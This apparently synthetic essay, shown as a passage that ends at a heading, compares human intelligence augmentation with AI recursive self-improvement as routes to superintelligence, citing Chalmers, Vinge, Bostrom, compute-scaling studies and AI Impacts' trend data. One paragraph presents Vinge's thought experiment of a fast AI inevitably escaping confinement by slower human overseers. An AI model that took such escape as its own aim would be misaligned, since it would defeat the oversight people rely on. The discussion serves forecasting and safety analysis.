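# Intelligence augmentation and AI self-design as routes to superintelligence

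## The question and the argument behind it

Superintelligence is a mind far beyond the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Since the 1960s, writers have described two main ways of reaching it. Intelligence augmentation makes human minds more capable through genes, drugs, implants, training or external tools. In AI self-design, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then take the research further.

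The two routes compete for the same researchers. Suppose engineers build AIs that think only as well as a capable person, but many times faster. These AIs could work as neuroscientists and psychologists on making people more intelligent, and might produce sudden gains that human scientists could not. But they might achieve more by working on AI instead. Which is more likely depends partly on how minds improve, and partly on practical matters, such as how long a child takes to grow up and how long a new model takes to train.

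### The terms and their edges

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defined a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Such a system would do more than win the top prizes in mathematics, medicine and engineering in a single year. If the comparison holds, the people who now win those prizes would not be able to understand most of its work.

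High scores on intelligence tests fall well short of superintelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) pointed out that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. He rightly counted such a team as a real increase over natural intelligence. But the tests measure differences among people, so a perfect score puts the team at the top of the human range and doesn't show that the team is far above it.

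An experiment on mice illustrates augmentation. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor on brain cells, and the mice became better at learning but also more sensitive to pain. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce, who advocates augmentation, imagined a person who copies the change and then makes a second genetic edit to dull the pain. The example shows the appeal of this route, because changing a single gene can matter, and also its awkwardness, because a gene seldom has only one effect.

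A person with a brain implant is harder to classify. In everyday terms, the implant is an aid to a human being. Chalmers instead stipulated that a mind with nonbiological parts counts as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent person with a brain implant would count as a greater-than-human AI. For comparing the two routes, it is more useful to go by what the research sets out to improve. An implant that helps a human brain remember or calculate is augmentation. That label fits less well as the implant takes over more of the thinking, and if the device did all of it while the brain only kept the body alive, the result would be an AI in a human body.

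AI self-design already exists in part. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 document from the AI company Anthropic, describes the company's own case. Press accounts differ on how much of the company's code its model Claude writes. The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder published *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Research also involves more than writing code to order, such as choosing what to do next. In an internal experiment, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026.

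A person working with an AI assistant is a borderline case between intelligence augmentation and AI self-design, because people still direct most such work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) drew on about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. An accountant who works this way gets more done but doesn't change the model, so this is augmentation by an external tool. When an engineer at an AI company works this way on code that helps train the next model, the session both augments the engineer and is a step in AI self-design.

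Augmentation research is deliberately defined to include work by either humans or AIs. AIs can therefore be the researchers on both routes, and the comparison is between two subjects they might study.

### Where the ideas come from

The engineer Douglas Engelbart drew up the first detailed programme for augmentation in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report to the United States Air Force's research office. He defined the aim as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. He proposed to improve the whole system of a trained person using artifacts, language and methods, without changing the brain. His best-known illustration is an architect at a screen three feet across, designing a house on a steep hillside with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk redraws the building from any angle and works out that one window will throw glare onto the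 road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to pursue later ones. This is a feedback loop, in which each improvement makes the researchers who produced it better at producing the next.

Three years later, the statistician I. J. Good described a similar loop for machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would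 be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many later quotations omit this condition. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

In the paper's abstract, Good wrote that building the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Only later machines, designed by ultraintelligent ones, might work on principles that he declined to guess at.

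In 1993, Vinge compared the two lines of thought and listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, the link between person and computer might grow so close that the pair counts as superhuman, or biology might improve the human intellect directly. He called the approach through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification and contrasted it with AI. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is merely fast, and doubted that speed alone would achieve much, since a dog's mind run at high speed might never reach a human insight.

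Chalmers gave the most careful statement of Good's reasoning in 2010. He used AI to mean artificial intelligence at least as good as an average human's, AI+ to mean artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and AI++ to mean superintelligence. His argument has three steps. First, there will be AI. Second, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, because engineers can probably extend the methods that produce AI, as they can improve almost any program or learning procedure. Third, if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, because a system that is better than people at designing AI can design a successor better than itself, which can do the same. Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. All three steps assume that nothing, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention, stops capable designers from using their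 abilities.

Good's loop could also work through enhanced human brains instead of machines. Chalmers observed that an enhanced person might find further methods of enhancement that ordinary people cannot, which would start a series of ever more intelligent people.

### The argument for a leap in augmentation

The following argument is a reconstruction that none of these authors put forward in full. It combines Engelbart's and Pearce's hopes for human improvement with the prospect of very fast AI researchers.

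1. Superfast human-level AIs would do more thinking about augmentation in a year than human researchers do in decades.
2. A shortage of such thinking is the main thing holding augmentation back.
3. Research can find large gains in human intelligence.
4. Each gain helps researchers to find the next.
5. Therefore augmentation would leap past anything that human researchers have achieved, and would lead to superintelligence.

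The case for premise 1 is mostly arithmetic. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person does a century of thinking in a year, even before accounting for the time people spend on sleep, teaching and meetings. One such AI would outpace a single scientist but not a whole field, so the premise also requires copies. A thousand people working on augmentation for thirty years would do 30,000 years of work. Three hundred AIs running at that speed would do the same amount in one year. Software is easy to copy, and some forecasts involve much larger numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

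Extra thinking speeds up a field only if the field is short of thinking, and the brain's complexity is a reason to believe that augmentation is. Pearce noted that the factors to weigh "soon snowball" once someone makes several genetic changes together. Fifty candidate edits, each of which a person might or might not have, allow about a million billion combinations. No laboratory could try them all, so somebody has to work out which few are worth trying. The relevant knowledge is also scattered across many fields. Engelbart counted dozens of disciplines, from mathematics to the life and social sciences, that could contribute to augmentation, and he expected an improvement from any one of them to lead to a chain of others. No human scientist masters that many disciplines, but a fast AI would have time to. If so, useful combinations of existing knowledge are going unnoticed because there is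 nobody to think them through. However, Pearce conceded that long-term randomised trials of genetic enhancement in people would take decades, and faster reasoning would not obviously shorten them.

On the size of the possible gains, Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached, or come close to, an upper limit on intelligence. Qualia Computing's *The Qualia Explosion* (2018) notes that humans and chimpanzees differ relatively little genetically but greatly in general intelligence, and infers that small changes to a mind can have very large effects, both in people who edit their own minds and in machines. Engelbart, by contrast, believed that native intelligence was unlikely to be what limited people's effectiveness, and that better tools and methods could bring gains comparable to the advance in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships. Either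 the biological arguments or Engelbart's could lead a reader to accept premise 3, but his concerns better equipment for the brain we already have rather than a better brain.

Premise 4 turns a run of improvements into an explosion. Chalmers called its underlying assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He found this plausible because small differences in ability among people already seem to make large differences to what they design. Turing's work, for example, led to the computer, while an average person's would not have. If every generation of designers is 10% more capable than the one before, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as capable as the people who began. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability levels off about 21% above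 its starting point. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has also described the subject as one of growth rates. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats an intelligence explosion as "cognitive reinvestment", in which minds use their added ability to make better minds.

*The Qualia Explosion* applies the same thesis to humans who edit their own minds with the help of AI. A geneticist who uses an edit to become more intelligent can then find a better edit, and so on. This loop is less direct when AIs do the research, because making humans more intelligent does not improve the AIs. Greater human intelligence then speeds up the research only if the augmented people contribute something the AIs cannot.

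The two parts of the conclusion need different support. Premises 1 to 3 would be enough for a leap, meaning a single jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. A large stock of undiscovered improvements and a sudden supply of thought to find them would produce a leap even if the improved people were no help in finding more. To reach superintelligence, gains must also keep producing further gains, as premise 4 requires, unless the stock of improvements is large enough to get there without this.

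### The rival claim

A critic can accept all of these premises and still think that the AIs would be working on the wrong problem, because they would reach superintelligence sooner by working on AI. This claim is about which route is faster, so it could be true even if augmentation would also eventually lead to superintelligence.

AI self-design has several advantages over biological enhancement. When AIs do AI research, they improve the same kind of thing as themselves, so a gain can go straight back into the work. Pearce had high hopes for biology, but he acknowledged that programmers can edit, test and debug software cheaply and rapidly, while genetic change in humans has always been slow. He expected gains from editing embryos and reproductive cells to build up over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, and for anything quicker he looked to adults editing their own genes. Chalmers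 suspected that enhancement which keeps a biological core would be "at best a first stage" in an intelligence explosion, because living tissue probably limits how fast a brain can process information and the brain's architecture may limit what it can think.

Machines may escape the limit on speed, at least for a while. Chalmers recounted an argument from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and from Yudkowsky, in which human-level AIs take two years to double the speed of the processors they run on. Being twice as fast, they make the next doubling in one year, the next in six months and the next in three, so an infinite series of doublings fits into four years. Physical law rules out the infinite version, but a few rounds would still leave the AIs far faster than when they started. Human neurons don't speed up in a comparable way when a person has a good idea. More recently, Anthropic has described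 a related scenario, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors and, as The Decoder reported, only computing power limits the pace.

Unlike some others who compared the two routes, Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than the machine route, because the hardest problems of development are already solved in humans.

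## Thinking faster and thinking better

Premise 1 is that superfast human-level AIs would do more thinking about augmentation in a year than human researchers do in decades. If such AIs exist and run in large numbers, this is hard to dispute as a claim about the amount of thinking. But this way of counting gives every year of thought the same value, no matter who does the thinking or in what order. A thousand years of ordinary thought might advance a field much less than we would expect from the number alone.

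An AI that thought exactly as well as a capable neuroscientist, but 1,000 times faster, could read more than eight million papers in a year if it spent an hour of its own time on each and never slept. It could spend ten years of its own time on a single hunch and finish in four days. But it could only have ideas that a capable neuroscientist could also have, given the same time to think. It also couldn't speed up anything outside itself. If a colleague took a minute to answer a question, the AI would wait nearly 17 hours by its own clock, and a week-long experiment would last 19 years.

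### Fast minds, many minds and better minds

Vinge separated speed from quality while arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given a few years of their own time, the prisoners would surely think of a way out. Vinge called this faster thinking "weak superhumanity". He thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than faster thinking, though he found it hard to say precisely what it would be like.

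Vinge used a speeded-up dog's mind to suggest the difference between thinking faster and thinking better, asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a later version by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, in which no increase in speed lets the dog beat a decent human at chess. The example is persuasive about dogs, but a human-level AI could keep notes and study its own thinking, which a dog cannot do. In the original version of his essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. No dog could do the rewiring, but an AI as good as a capable scientist might be able to rewire itself, or us.

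In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. The AIs in premise 1 are fast and numerous. Chalmers's definition of superintelligence, a mind as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse, is closer to quality superintelligence.

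Bostrom also had a reason to think the distinction might not matter in the end. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to his book, explains that he separated what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first building something else. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach because they suit different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because any of them could eventually create the others. Fast AIs working on augmentation would therefore not need superhuman ideas about the brain at the start, provided they could eventually build a mind that has them.

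### A thousand years of thought in one year

An AI running at 1,000 times human speed does 1,000 years of thinking in a calendar year, the same amount as 1,000 people working for that year. Whether the two are equally useful depends on how well the work can be divided.

Suppose that a thousand genes each need a year of separate study. The thousand people finish in a year by taking one gene each, and the AI finishes in the same time by working through them in turn. Suppose instead that a theory of intelligence takes fifty steps, each of which takes a person a year and can't begin until the previous step is complete. The AI finishes in 18 days. The thousand people need fifty years, because most of them have nothing useful to do at any given time.

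By this reasoning, a fast mind never does worse than a group with the same total thinking time, and it doesn't have to explain itself to colleagues. *Superintelligence 5* considers one exception, that a group brings varied knowledge and approaches, but suggests that a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times. This answer is only partly convincing, because a person who misses a flaw in an argument often misses it again on a second reading.

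A fast mind has an abundance of what Yudkowsky called "serial causal depth", the number of events that can happen one after another. Some inventions depend on earlier ones, so nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Computers have far more serial depth than brains. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so a brain can take at most about a hundred sequential steps in that time. Yudkowsky calculated that a nonstop conversation lasting 150,000 years, with one statement every five seconds, would contain about a trillion statements. An ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out about a hundred times as many sequential operations in a day.

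An operation is much smaller than a statement, however, and an AI may need a vast number of operations for each thought. Yudkowsky allowed that the first advanced AI might think slowly even while using a large share of the world's computing power. The factor of 1,000 is therefore an assumption, and how much such a speedup would help varies by field. Yudkowsky wrote that the speed of human thought is the only limit in theoretical mathematics, while astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited by their telescope time. How much of augmentation research is spent waiting is a separate question from how good the thinking is.

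Yudkowsky used a chess game to illustrate the returns from adding more people to a problem. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team representing the rest of the world. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example.

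He thought science scales just as badly. Far more scientists worked between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, yet he saw no corresponding rise in real progress. He mostly blamed human institutions and the slowness of speech, which AIs could avoid by copying a skill, or even a half-finished thought, from one to another. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter also blamed the way people organise science. Another, who had done experiments on graphene, replied that the easy experiments had already been done and that each new one was much harder than the last. If that is the main reason for the slowdown, copying won't prevent it, because the AIs would face the same hard problems.

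### Where speed ends and intelligence begins

Thinking much faster can start to look like thinking better. In a reply to critics of his 2010 paper, Chalmers argued that even if human minds are already close to the best possible design, greater speed and larger numbers of minds might produce something very near superintelligence. He imagined a being that could match in one second the work of the Manhattan Project, in which hundreds of brilliant people spent five years building the first atomic bombs. He wrote that the gap between this being and us might be smaller than the one between a human and a mouse, but would be at least as large as the one between a human and a dog.

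To fit five years into one second, a mind would have to run about 158 million times faster than a person. Much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building reactors and factories, so the example works best as a claim about the project's thinking. It is still a striking case of superhuman achievement. But physicists understood the work while they were doing it, and later students learned it from textbooks, which no dog will ever do. Chalmers's being would accomplish far more than people could, but it might not produce any idea that they couldn't follow at their own pace.

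In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) explained why it is hard to separate speed from intelligence. He imagined an agent that acts on its surroundings and observes the results. If both speed up equally, their interaction stays the same and the agent would not notice. If only the surroundings speed up, the agent receives more information before each action and can make better decisions. If only the agent speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation, and its decisions should again improve. An outsider who sees better decisions has some reason to call the agent more intelligent. But Hutter suspected that any mind can do only so much with a given amount of information, and a superfast AI studying slow human brains would be short of information.

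Chess shows how far speed can go in a favourable case. A program could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game and choosing the best. This simple method needs only time, though more than our universe could supply. Hutter contrasted such searches with learning in complex situations, where many algorithms stop short of the best answer however much computing power they have. Chalmers answered that people can distinguish gains in speed from gains in method reasonably well, and can then stipulate which to call intelligence. The question for premise 1 is whether a human-quality method, given far more time, arrives at results that nobody could otherwise have had.

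### Whether enough ordinary thought becomes extraordinary

The best reason to think that faster thinking leads to better thinking comes from history. Yudkowsky pointed out that people in the early twenty-first century can do things that nobody in the eleventh imagined. Human brains have changed little, if at all, in between, and he attributed the difference mainly to the time needed for discoveries that had to follow one another. An AI running 1,000 times as fast as a person would do a thousand years of thinking every year. If a thousand years of human-quality thinking led from medieval medicine to gene editing, another thousand might lead to better brains.

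The parallel is imperfect because those thousand years also contained experiments, new instruments and a steady supply of new people, which one mind thinking alone would lack. Vinge doubted that a mind of fixed capacity could stay productive for so long. After a few thousand years, he wrote, it would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". Engineers could start fresh copies and give them the old ones' notes, but the copies would still share any blind spots the original had.

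A more abstract argument comes from the theory of computation. Given unlimited time, anyone who can follow rules with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, including simulating a better mind. Yudkowsky imagined immortal people who cannot understand linear algebra simulating the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. He observed that they would still not understand linear algebra, because the understanding would be in the tape.

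Someone who only wants the answers may not mind that, but the simulation would take far too long. By a common rough estimate, the brain performs ten million billion operations a second. An AI that thought 1,000 times faster than a person, and did one operation per second of its own time, would need more than 300,000 years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought. A separate computer could run the simulation far faster, but only if someone already had the description of von Neumann's brain or a design for a better one. Finding that design is the hard part, and the argument doesn't make it easier.

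The opposing argument is that a mind may be unable to grasp some ideas however long it thinks. Yudkowsky suspected that some people cannot learn linear algebra, and Hutter remarked that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. If the step from humans to superintelligence is like the step from dogs to humans, researchers at our level could work on it for a thousand years and still lack the concepts they need.

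This objection isn't decisive, because designers don't have to understand a better mind fully before making one. Evolution produced human intelligence through variation and selection, without any understanding. Researchers with ordinary minds can use the same method as long as they can tell a better result from a worse one. A great deal of human-quality thinking can therefore probably produce better-than-human thinking where researchers can recognise improvements, but it may make no progress where they can't.

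### What current AI systems gain from longer thinking

Researchers can partly test these ideas with language models by giving the same model more time to think or running more copies of it. A model reasons by writing out tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the faster a system produces tokens, the more reasoning it can do in the same time. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) distinguishes sequential methods, in which later steps build on earlier ones, from parallel methods, in which separate attempts run independently. Sequential methods correspond to the one fast mind, and parallel methods to the thousand people.

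In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave recent models ten to a thousand times their usual token budgets. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects, also rose by about 12 points when the budget went from 64,000 to five million tokens. The gains varied widely between models. On a test of medical conversations, going from 16,000 to ten million tokens added less than half a point.

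Newer models made better use of the extra thinking. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger thinking budgets. This fits the dog example rather well, since better minds gain more from extra time.

Feedback on whether an answer was correct also helped on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that could keep submitting answers gained 25 points over their first attempt when the testers told them whether each answer was correct, and 9 points without that feedback. Feedback made a smaller difference on one software benchmark and no significant difference on the other three tests.

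Even where longer thinking keeps helping, each extra token helps less. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that accuracy in competitive programming rises roughly with the logarithm of the length of reasoning, so each tenfold increase in length adds about the same gain. If that pattern held at larger scales, a thousand times as much thinking would raise accuracy only about three times as much as ten times as much thinking would.

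*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar limit in four AI agent systems, which are models that work through a task in many steps. It measured performance on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where a side with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. Starting again many times and keeping the best attempt gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest token budgets, every system gained less than that by continuing the same attempt, so its extra tokens would have helped more in new attempts. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that beyond a certain length, further thinking can make a model's answers worse.

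*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents whose task was to train other models, which is close to the work described in premise 1. It reports that extra tokens helped the agents when the goal was a model that could do school-level mathematics, although about 90% of that gain came in the first half of the token budget. On a much harder competition test, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem. The researchers concluded that the agents had used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and had not found a better one.

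The limits change as models improve. *Infrathon* (2026) had two of the strongest models of late 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, work on speeding up the software that AI systems run on. It compared one long run with two or four short runs with the same total computing time, and the long run won nine of 12 comparisons. Its advantage was clearest on whole systems, where it won all four comparisons. On smaller components, the best of four short runs did slightly better than the long one.

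### What they gain from many copies

The most impressive result from running many copies also comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run, equivalent to about a hundred years of work by a single agent. But Noam Brown, who leads much of the company's public discussion of such work, attributed less than 10% of the success to the agents' teamwork and most of it to the power of the underlying model. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026), Brown also thought that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well.

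Smaller experiments have had similar results. Understanding AI reports that when Anthropic tested teams of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 or 30 caught up given more time. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concluded from this kind of evidence that adding agents helps much more with solving problems sooner than with solving harder ones. Part of the reason may be that, as *Share More, Search Less* (2026) points out, copies that think separately don't share their discoveries and so repeat one another's work.

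Whether a team of AI agents does better than a single agent depends on how the task divides. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments that all used the same token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could study sales, costs and markets separately, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On planning in the game Minecraft, where each action changes the starting point for the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

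There is evidence that teams of agents can sometimes do more than save time. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley found that teams scored higher on certain benchmarks than single agents with plenty of time, and that only a team could finish one of the tasks. Understanding AI notes that it is unclear whether this extends beyond a few examples. If it does, Naam's conclusion is too pessimistic.

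Economists use a simple model of crowding in which N workers make progress N^λ times as fast as one. The exponent λ is 1 when the work divides perfectly and closer to 0 the more the workers get in each other's way. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimated λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, a thousand agents make progress 32 to 126 times as fast as one.

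This correction does not weaken Premise 1. The earlier arithmetic treated a thousand people working for thirty years as equal to 300 AIs working for one year at a hundred times human speed. If λ is 0.6 for both, the AIs get about 60% more done, because there are fewer of them to get in each other's way and each has a hundred years to build on its own results instead of thirty. A developer choosing between more speed and more copies should therefore usually choose speed.

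The results on longer thinking are less encouraging for augmentation. Many copies of an AI could divide up the work of choosing among combinations of genetic edits, and one fast mind with a long time to think would be well suited to developing a theory of how brains produce intelligence. In both cases, though, the AIs would lack quick feedback. A programming test can show within minutes whether a program runs, but it may take years to find out whether a change to a human brain has made the person more intelligent.

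## What would count as a discontinuous gain

Suppose people who receive a new treatment score ten points higher on an intelligence test than they would have without it. Whether this gain is discontinuous depends on how fast human intelligence was already rising and on whether the test accurately measures the change.

### Jumps, faster rates and accelerating growth

People use "discontinuous" for at least three patterns of progress. A field that has been gaining 3 points a decade could show any of them. In a jump, it gains 30 points in a single year and then goes back to 3 points a decade. In a lasting rise in the rate, it gains 3 points a year from some date onwards, without a very large gain in any single year. In accelerating growth, it gains 3 points in one decade, 6 in the next and 12 in the one after, with no sudden change at any date.

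The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuous" only for a sudden step in either the level or the rate of progress, and describes a single accelerating trend as "continuous, but fast". World economic output over the past 10,000 years shows why people disagree about which gains are discontinuous. It fits one curve that keeps getting steeper, but on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks sudden.

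AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical trends in technology, includes examples of all three patterns. Argon flashes increased the brightness of the brightest artificial light by as much as roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before the first jet-propelled cars and by 164 miles per hour a year afterwards, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of the linear trend across all records. The Royal Navy's largest warships grew along a steepening curve between 1637 and 1876, and no ship was more than ten years ahead of that curve.

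The leap in the argument for augmentation is a jump in level. Premise 1 alone doesn't imply one. If fast AIs supply a century of thinking every year, and thinking is what the field lacks, the rate of progress should be higher for as long as they keep working. This would look like a jump if the AIs found a large stock of improvements almost at once, or if many improvements from a long trial were announced on the same day. If each gain helps produce the next, as Premise 4 holds, growth should accelerate.

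*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two reasons why a technology might improve suddenly. Sometimes nothing works until every part is in place, as with the atomic bomb. Sometimes so few people are working on a problem that one team can make several breakthroughs in a row, as the Wright brothers did with wing shapes, a light engine and a method of control. Guns had neither feature, and early ones were in some ways worse than crossbows and improved through many small inventions. Augmentation might resemble early flight if its progress has been limited by a shortage of researchers, since a sudden supply of AI scientists could then get further than all earlier researchers. If progress has instead been limited by slow experiments, the comparison is much weaker.

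### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose the best result five years ago was 600 units and the trend had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate and took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. In general:

size of jump in years = (new level − last level) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last level

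AI Impacts treats a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large. It also judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to stand out from it.

Nuclear weapons pass this test easily. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump in explosive power per kilogram at about 7,000 years of earlier progress. There is no clear sign that explosive power per dollar also improved at first. In 2014 prices, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 for every ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. This comparison is rough, partly because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

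Penicillin does not qualify as a discontinuous gain, which is more surprising. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis. The largest departure from the trend was about five years of progress around 1940, before there was enough American penicillin to treat even ten people. The older treatment, with arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90% of patients who completed it. But it took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. As AI Impacts notes, penicillin cut the treatment to about eight days, which let far more people finish it. Penicillin was a huge improvement for patients, and deaths fell quickly, but they were already falling.

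Similarly, a treatment for intelligence might greatly raise the scores of the few people who receive it in its first year while barely changing a country's average. Anyone who claims a discontinuous gain therefore has to specify whether it is in the best individual, the people treated or the whole population.

Large jumps are rare even in trends that seem likely to contain them. AI Impacts picked 38 such trends, and 12 had at least one jump that was both large and clear. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. Most of the large jumps, clear or not, were in single features of a product, such as the height of a building. Of 16 such trends, 11 had a jump of more than a century's progress, while none of the six trends that came closer to measuring what a product is for had one. A possible explanation in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* is that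 people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and so find many small ones. Six trends are too few to settle the matter, but it would not be surprising if a treatment produced a jump in how many digits people can remember while their ability to do research improved only gradually.

### The same history on two scales

Chalmers pointed out that if any claim about an intelligence explosion holds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some other measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

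If each generation of minds scores twice as high as the one before, the scores run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, reaching 1,024 after ten doublings. If we count the doublings instead, the same minds score 0, 1, 2, 3 and eventually 10, which is a straight line. Both scales put the minds in the same order. A scale that stretches the top end can likewise make steady progress look explosive.

The choice of scale changes how many years of past progress a sudden jump equals, though it can't make the jump gradual. Suppose a score doubles every decade until it reaches 8, then goes straight to 64. Counted in doublings, the jump equals 30 years of progress. Counted in points, it equals 140 years, because the score rose by 56 points after gaining 4 in the previous decade. By AI Impacts' thresholds, the jump is moderate on the first scale and large on the second.

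The choice of trend line has a similar effect. AI Impacts estimated that the *Great Eastern*, an enormous Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing at a constant percentage rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the growth rate itself had been rising.

Chalmers responded by allowing only measures that agree reasonably well with our ordinary judgements of intelligence. He also suggested defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. That would stop a long series of ever smaller gains from counting as superintelligence, but it requires a scale on which "100 times as intelligent" means something.

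His other suggestion seems more practical. He would look at particular abilities, such as programming or some kind of reasoning, instead of intelligence. We can ask which problems a mind can solve, how long it takes and how often it succeeds. These measures can be rescaled too, but we can at least check what an improvement consists of.

### What IQ can measure

IQ is a poor scale for measuring intelligence all the way up to superintelligence because it shows only how a person did compared with a sample of other people. As Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) explain in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, test makers give a new test to a large sample and set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, at 15. If everybody improved equally and the test makers drew a new sample, the average would go back to 100.

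The IQ scale has no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. Very high scores are also too rare to calibrate. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in a billion has an IQ of 190 or more, and fewer than one in 70 billion has an IQ of 200 or more. Since only about eight billion people are alive, no test maker could find enough people to work out what performance should earn a score of 200, let alone 300.

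Tests can miss gains even below that point. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) examined a British study that had estimated adult intelligence using a numeracy test with only 23 possible scores. People already near the top could not score above full marks, so the test would miss any improvement beyond that. To detect large gains, researchers would need harder questions than the usual tests contain.

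IQ is useful for comparing ordinary methods of improving people, since these have all left people within the human range. It may be less useful beyond that range because, as Chalmers observed, abilities that go together in people may not go together in other kinds of mind. We can guess a good deal about a person's reasoning from their vocabulary, but the same guess might be wrong about an AI or a heavily altered brain.

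### What schooling has achieved

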